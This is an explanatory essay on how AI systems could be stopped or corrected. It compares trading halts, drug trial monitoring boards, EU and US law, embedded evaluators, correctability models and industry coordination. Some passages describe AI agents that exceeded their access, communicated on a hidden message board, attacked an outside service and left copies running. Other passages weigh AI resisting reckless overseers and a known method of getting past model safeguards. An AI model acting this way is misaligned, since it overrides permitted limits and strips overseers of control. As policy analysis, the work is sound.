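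The market-wide trading halt did not trigger that day because it required a 10% fall, even though some shares traded for a penny. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades with the most extreme prices, and regulators responded by adding automatic pauses for individual shares.

Knight Capital, a trading firm, had no comparable safeguard against its own software. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update reactivated old code on one of its servers. That code sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

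The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers. At Knight's average rate of loss, taking thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm would have cost about $300 million. A rule that stopped the program once its losses or orders passed a limit would have made the diagnosis far less urgent.

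AI developers could copy the part that Knight lacked. A machine could cut off an agent that contacts a forbidden server, just as a trading program can stop itself when it exceeds a spending limit. The comparison is weaker for halting a whole model or a whole race:

- An exchange can measure prices every second, and everyone agrees on what they are. Nobody has a comparable measure of how misaligned a model is.
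- Every trade on an exchange passes through its computers. A model may have copies in several data centres, and its agents may leave programs running elsewhere.
- A market halt stops all the traders at once, so none of them gains by carrying on. A developer that halts its own model leaves its rivals running.
- Exchanges can cancel some bad trades afterwards, but nobody can make a thief forget a stolen password or recall every copy of a stolen model.

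A price limit also works best against a sudden fall. If a model's flaw appears gradually and stays below every threshold, an automatic halt may never trigger.

### Could an independent board decide?

Clinical trials use outsiders where a simple automatic limit would not be enough. While a trial is running, an independent monitoring board compares the results of patients who received the new drug with those of patients who didn't. The company usually can't see these comparisons. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is causing harm, is clearly working or has no realistic chance of working. It often applies statistical limits that the researchers set before the trial began.

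In December 2006, a board told the drug company Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died in a trial of about 15,000 people, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug almost immediately, although it had spent around $800 million on it and other companies were developing similar drugs.

A board like this addresses several of the reasons that organisations carry on after a warning. Its members have no launch date to meet and no share in the drug's profits. They see the evidence before anyone in the company can explain it away, and they apply a limit that was set before the results came in. The board only advises, and the company decides. But a company that ignored its advice would have to answer to the doctors running the trial, the ethics committees that allowed it and the regulator whose approval it needs to sell the drug.

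An AI board would have weaker evidence than a board monitoring a medical trial. A trial has a comparison group and deaths are easy to count, whereas a developer's newest model has no comparison group and experts may disagree about whether an odd result is dangerous. Medical boards often meet only every few months, but an AI board would have to be available within hours during a fast takeoff. And if no regulator had to approve the model, the developer could ignore the board's advice and continue.

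### Does the law let anyone else stop an AI?

All the company rules so far depend on the developer's consent. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that developers need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios, which reports her comments, adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will do so. A law could require them to take that time.

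The best-known provision is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Developers don't have to comply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

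Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring or critical infrastructure. It gives the stop button to the people overseeing the system, who usually work for the organisation using it, but doesn't require them to press it on any particular evidence. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which is the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Separate provisions let the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, so an outsider can act against the developer's wishes once a model is on sale.

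In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. People often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. Green also warned that a human overseer can make a faulty system look acceptable and can take the blame when it fails. He wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works.

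His study covers tools such as those that help officials assess risk, so it doesn't show how well engineers would supervise an AI agent. But a stop button could be tested the same way. A developer could stage a realistic emergency without warning its staff and measure how long they take to halt every copy of the model.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, gives an example of a stop button that nobody used. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The danger was visible, and anyone present had permission to stop the escalator.

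Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice rather than a device. In his view, the law has to make a stop technically possible and also settle who may stop a system, what evidence they need and whose knowledge counts. He surveyed 40 rules and guidelines on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

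He also used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. For most informational, economic and social harms, people lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop it. For physical harms and AI agents, they more often lacked the technical ability. The models' judgements about what someone could have done are uncertain, but the difference is plausible. A court can order a company to remove a chatbot, while an agent may have spread its work across several systems before anyone finds the first one.

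OpenAI had a similar problem in July. Ten days after it first began stopping the models behind the attack, it was still finding copies, and a legal order to halt the models would not have helped it find them.

The US government has already stopped frontier models against their developer's wishes. In June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a known way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. After training a filter to block the method, Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

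The stop was fast and ended after a specific repair. But the government used export controls, a strange tool for dealing with a flawed AI because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners. An executive order signed a week earlier expressly did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but it did so under protest and under voluntary agreements. No American statute yet specifies who may halt an AI agent or on what evidence.

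Anthropic has supported two different answers. Amodei proposed letting the government block models that fail safety tests. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress, and that leaked in October, was much weaker. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

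The agents' behaviour in May and June would almost certainly not have met that standard. Staff had seen a message board, some forbidden internet access and scanning of an internal network, none of which proved that a disaster was imminent. A judge would have needed evidence that OpenAI's own leaders did not yet have. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no law, though an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the parts about state law.

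Perez proposes that developers have a legal duty to keep every part of an agent's system stoppable, and that authorities have emergency power to order a stop at the level of infrastructure. They could, for example, order a cloud provider to cut off a model's computing power. The provider could do this even if the developer refused to stop the model or had lost control of it, but the authorities would still need to know which computers to target. Perez also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence.

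### What can an evaluator inside the company do?

To address the lack of evidence, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026. These are independent experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they have begun work. OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

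Evaluators could shorten the time between a warning and a decision. If one had sat with the OpenAI team that found the agents' message board in May, the news might have reached the company's leaders before the July break-in. Evaluators could also check whether a company followed its own rules, such as pausing a run within 30 minutes or keeping a new model away from capability research for 14 days.

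The early results are mixed. METR's stay inside Anthropic produced an independent estimate of how fast the company's AI was improving. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz finds that evaluators still lack the full access they were promised.

Access also doesn't give evaluators the authority to stop a model. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervisors can act on what they find because the law lets their agency restrict the bank's business or close it. An evaluator who finds a dangerous model today can warn the developer's managers and, if the contract permits, the public, but the managers decide whether to stop. Under the law Amodei wants, the evaluator could take the same evidence to a regulator with the power to block the model.

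## Does correctability help only in slow, coordinated worlds?

A developer seems to gain little from an AI that accepts correction if its managers won't stop a dangerous model, or if a rival would overtake the company before it finished a repair. Perhaps correctability helps only when AI advances slowly and competitors stop together.

In the six-step chain, let a be the probability that the AI permits correction, and let Q be the product of the other five probabilities. The chance of a successful correction is a × Q, so making the AI fully correctable adds

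(1 − a) × Q.

This gain is proportional to Q, the chance that people complete a correction, so correctability helps at least a little whenever Q is above zero. The claim that it helps only in slow, coordinated worlds is more plausible if it means that the gain is too small to matter in a fast race.

### How much would correctability add in each world?

The next table shows the chain for four worlds. All the probabilities are illustrative. The last row shows what developers gain by making an AI always correctable instead of correctable half the time.

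| | Slow, coordinated | Fast, coordinated | Slow, racing | Fast, racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw shows | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Someone notices in time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Overseers stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The repair works | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| They finish before a rival makes it irrelevant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Success with a fully correctable AI | 37% | 21% | 9% | 0.9% |
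| Gain from full correctability | 18 points | 10 points | 5 points | 0.4 points |

On these numbers, correctability is worth about 40 times as much in the slow, coordinated world as in the fast race. More willing overseers would narrow that gap only slightly. If overseers in the fast race stopped four times in five instead of one in five, the chance of success would rise only from 0.9% to 3.5%, because they would still have too little time for the repair.

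The fast, coordinated world does better than the slow race because a joint stop pauses all the rivals, which gives everyone time to finish. Different numbers could reverse that order. If AI moved so fast that people noticed only one flaw in ten in time, for example, they would rarely use an agreement to stop.

### Why might it still matter in a fast race?

The table assumes that the other five steps stay the same when the AI becomes correctable, which is probably wrong. According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, Harms uses "corrigible" for an AI that also reports things that might be going wrong. Its reports would make flaws easier to notice and give overseers clearer grounds to stop. In the earlier off-switch example, a good warning justified stopping at a loss about seven times as large as a vague warning could justify.

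Suppose these reports raise the first two probabilities in the table from 0.6 to 0.9 in the fast race, the chance of stopping from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of a working repair from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance of success then rises from 0.9% to 5.8%, and the gain from correctability rises from 0.4 percentage points to more than 5. However, the AI can report only flaws it recognises in itself.

Stopping the model once may also be enough, without any repair. A developer that locks a dangerous model away and returns to an older one needs only the first four steps of the chain. In the fast race, those four steps would succeed 7% of the time with a fully correctable AI, or 32% if the AI also reported its own flaws. The stop would be most valuable just before the model began training its successor, since the flaw could otherwise pass to every later model. But the developer would then be behind, and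 nothing would prevent a rival from building a model with the same flaw.

People in a fast race also can choose only between an AI that allows a second attempt and one that doesn't, because the slow, coordinated world isn't available to them. Even a 0.9% chance of correcting a flaw is better than none. This argument is good if correctability requires giving up nothing else, but it is weaker if the developer has to give up something that would have protected people when correction failed, such as the AI's own values.

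Harms proposes giving up those values and building an AI whose only goal is to defer. He calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and thinks slowing AI research would be much wiser. He thinks stopping the race to superintelligence matters most, and offers corrigibility as a way to improve the odds if developers carry on anyway. He wants people to start testing the idea now. When he spoke to Wiblin in October 2025, he knew of almost no experiments on it and effectively nobody working on corrigibility full-time.

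His position allows for both corrigibility research and a slowdown, because training small corrigible models does not prevent a government from negotiating one. The two aims could still conflict if developers treated the research as a reason to keep racing. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts this kind of backfiring for some safety improvements.

### Could a deferential AI make a race worse?

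An AI that defers to its overseers will defer to reckless ones too. It might report that its successor shows signs of deception, be told that the launch will go ahead anyway, and return to work on the successor. An AI that refused would at least slow the project down. During a race, when overseers are under the most pressure to ignore warnings, the AI's reluctance might be the only remaining obstacle to a reckless launch.

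Overseers could also use the AI to seize power. A coup has always needed many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Many capable, obedient AIs could do much of that work without objecting. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Sam Altman warned in September that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in one person or company. Correctability reduces the first danger but may increase the second.

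This objection is strongest in a fast race, where correctability helps least. Suppose a seizure of power would be as bad as an uncorrected flaw. In the table's fast race, making a flawed AI fully correctable would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a seizure by more than 0.4 percentage points. In the slow, coordinated world, it would have to raise that chance by more than 18 points. If the AI reported its own flaws, the threshold in the fast race would be about 5 points.

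One reply is that an AI that resists bad overseers may also resist good ones, because it has to tell them apart using values that may be faulty. Its resistance reliably protects people only if those values are sound, and in that case the AI needs less correction.

A corrigible AI can also refuse an order, as long as it doesn't resist correction. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this position. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, but it also asks Claude not to undermine its overseers' ability to shut it down or retrain it. Overseers could then train the refusal away, but that would take time, and they would probably need help from engineers who might object or tell someone. An AI trained only to defer would have no such refusal to remove, so the objection is stronger against Harms's proposal than against Anthropic's.

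Developers could also reduce both dangers by changing who counts as an overseer. If an AI accepts an unusual order only when a manager, a board member and an outside evaluator all approve it, no single person can use it for a coup. Any one of them should be able to stop the AI, since requiring all three to agree before halting a dangerous model would recreate the delays of June and July 2026. But the rule helps only if the other overseers cannot quietly replace the evaluator.

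### How coordinated is the world now?

Harms describes people in AI companies who worry about what they are building but feel like "just one player in this system". They expect somebody less worried to build it if they don't. In 2026, the companies' leaders began saying publicly that the whole industry should slow down.

| Step in 2026 | What it asks for | What binds | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
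| Anthropic's pledge, June | A slowdown if every rival joins | Nothing until all of them join | Nothing yet |
| Statements by four leaders, 12 September | Slower progress, with evaluators inside companies | Public promises | Whether the evaluators have begun work |
| US–China incident channel and talks, September | Warnings about AI incidents | No duty to slow down | Whether the two sides talk |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing in law | Whatever the auditors publish |
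| Amodei's essay, 30 November | A law that slows the most advanced AI | Anthropic's own promises, until Congress acts | Some of what evaluators see |
| Altman and Brockman's essay, 30 November | Shared limits on superintelligence | Nothing yet | Figures that OpenAI calculates itself |

All of these steps depend on consent. Anthropic's June pledge suits an assurance game, in which each party cooperates if the others do, but a single refusal releases everyone. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. A pledge that took effect once the three closest rivals joined would be harder to escape, though it would leave other rivals free to catch up.

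*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the September statements came within nine hours of one another. Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them gave a date, a speed or a penalty. The firmest commitments were Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit evaluators.

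The White House accord extended a similar idea to more companies, including Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that it covers how each company supervises itself. A company could have excellent auditors and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

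Amodei welcomes the information-sharing agreement with China as a hotline for reporting incidents and a first step towards more cooperation. If either country ever halted a project, prompt news of the stop could help the other to stop too, though the other country would still need some way to confirm the message.

### What could a wider agreement check?

In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Both sides might next agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He argues that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares the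 limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

The comparison with missiles is imperfect because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, planes and missiles are much easier to count than AI, and tests of what an AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. An inspector can see a data centre from a satellite but can't see whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Two governments could therefore both keep to a speed limit and still accuse each other of cheating. More hopefully, the paper mentions that advanced AI could help countries monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments.

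Amodei thinks that without China's participation, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China. In the passage of his November essay that StanislavKrym quotes, he writes that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. American companies that paused together would still have more time than one that paused alone. They could fit four six-week rounds of correction into six months or eight into 12, while a company three months ahead of its nearest American rival could fit two.

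If a fast takeoff made rivals' task length double every month instead of every four months, the American companies would have only six and a half to 13 weeks, or one to two rounds. A national agreement can therefore substitute for an international one while progress is slow, but only briefly once progress speeds up.

Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds the argument that China would close the lead weaker than Amodei does, partly because he doubts China would then advance the frontier much itself. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. In January, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that he would support a pause if every competitor joined. In November, he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build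 it safely. A pause that included everyone would address only the first of these reasons. If the other two are enough for him to oppose a pause, better verification would not persuade him to stop, though it might persuade him to go slower.

### Do the two November essays agree?

Both essays propose requiring developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they move to more capable AI. Amodei wants Congress to write the requirement into law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on it instead.

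In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also worry that even an AI that shared human values perfectly might be beyond people's control if they could no longer understand it. This is their reason for limiting superintelligence. Correctability alone might not remove the danger, because overseers with every power to stop an AI might never see a reason to if they could not follow what it was doing.

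OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender people's control of the future. As a first step towards a common standard, it has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, which it proposes as a measure of a model's intelligence. But OpenAI calculates these figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's essay also sets no penalty for breaking the limits it proposes. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a great deal (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

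### Who objects to slowing down?

David Sacks, a former official in Donald Trump's administration, argues that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted rules that suited them. The companies partly met his challenge that autumn, when OpenAI paused training and Anthropic delayed it. Neither the pause nor the delay tested whether they would sustain a slowdown for a year.

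Trump objects to limits on speed more than to safety measures in general. He approved the voluntary accord and the talks with China. But Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he has said that a smart president is all the country needs to keep AI under control. A president who thinks this way could make it hard for American companies to promise China anything, because their government would not back the promise.

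Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that "America must win the global AI competition" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Huang did not directly oppose a slowdown in the statement, and Nvidia signed the accord. But he defended open models, which would shorten the lead that American companies could use for a joint pause. He and Amodei had disagreed about open models and China all year (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it would probably lose sales in a long slowdown.

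Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes some law more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

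### Would a joint slowdown break competition law?

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If two car makers agreed to delay their new models, they would save money and leave their customers with older cars. A court could see an agreement between developers to delay new AI models in much the same way.

Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected that argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

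The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to and who enforces it. They can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, and if it passes, they would be following the law rather than a private agreement. They can also usually agree on technical safety standards, which courts judge by their effects. An agreement among developers to limit their products' capabilities is much riskier, so Altman and Brockman's version probably needs legal protection more than Amodei's does. Amodei's first essay already asked for the American government's help in coordinating the companies.

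According to ABC News, Altman said in September that OpenAI did not have to wait for new laws or a competition-law exemption before working on safety. He is right about anything a company does alone. OpenAI did not need a rival's agreement to pause in September, nor did Anthropic to delay its next model. Competition law becomes an obstacle when one company wants the others to promise to do the same, a promise that would make a long pause practical.

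### When do correctability and coordination reinforce each other?

In the table's fast race, the chance of success is 0.4% with an AI that permits correction half the time. That chance rises by 0.4 percentage points if developers only make the AI fully correctable, by 10 points if they only coordinate, and by 20 points if they do both, which is nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. Coordination gives developers time to finish a repair, and full correctability ensures that the AI permits it.

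A correctable AI could also make an agreement easier to reach. Rivals may accept a six-week pause for a known repair when they would reject an open-ended one. If the AI reports a flaw that other companies' models probably share, its developer can show them the evidence, which gives them their own reason to stop. For this to work, the developer has to share its evidence promptly, everyone has to know what result will end the pause, and someone has to be able to check that the others have stopped. The developers also must not use the AI's correctability as an excuse to take more risks.

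Coordination can replace correctability if everyone stops development before anyone has built an AI strong enough to resist correction. A ban like Casar and Sanders's would not depend on any AI's cooperation. But it would have to last until researchers knew how to build such an AI safely, and it would fail if one capable developer kept working in secret.

Correctability can substitute for coordination when a developer's lead is longer than the time a repair takes, as it may be for a familiar flaw that already has a test. But correcting one developer's AI doesn't protect people from another's. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41%, and eliminating one developer's risk would still leave it at 34%.

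The total would fall much further if the others copied its methods, which they could do without agreeing to slow down. Amodei relies on this in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few people have mentioned it. A method of making AI correctable could spread this way if it were cheap and did not make models less useful. A promise to stop for two months would spread less easily, because a company that copied it would lose those two months to any rival that didn't.
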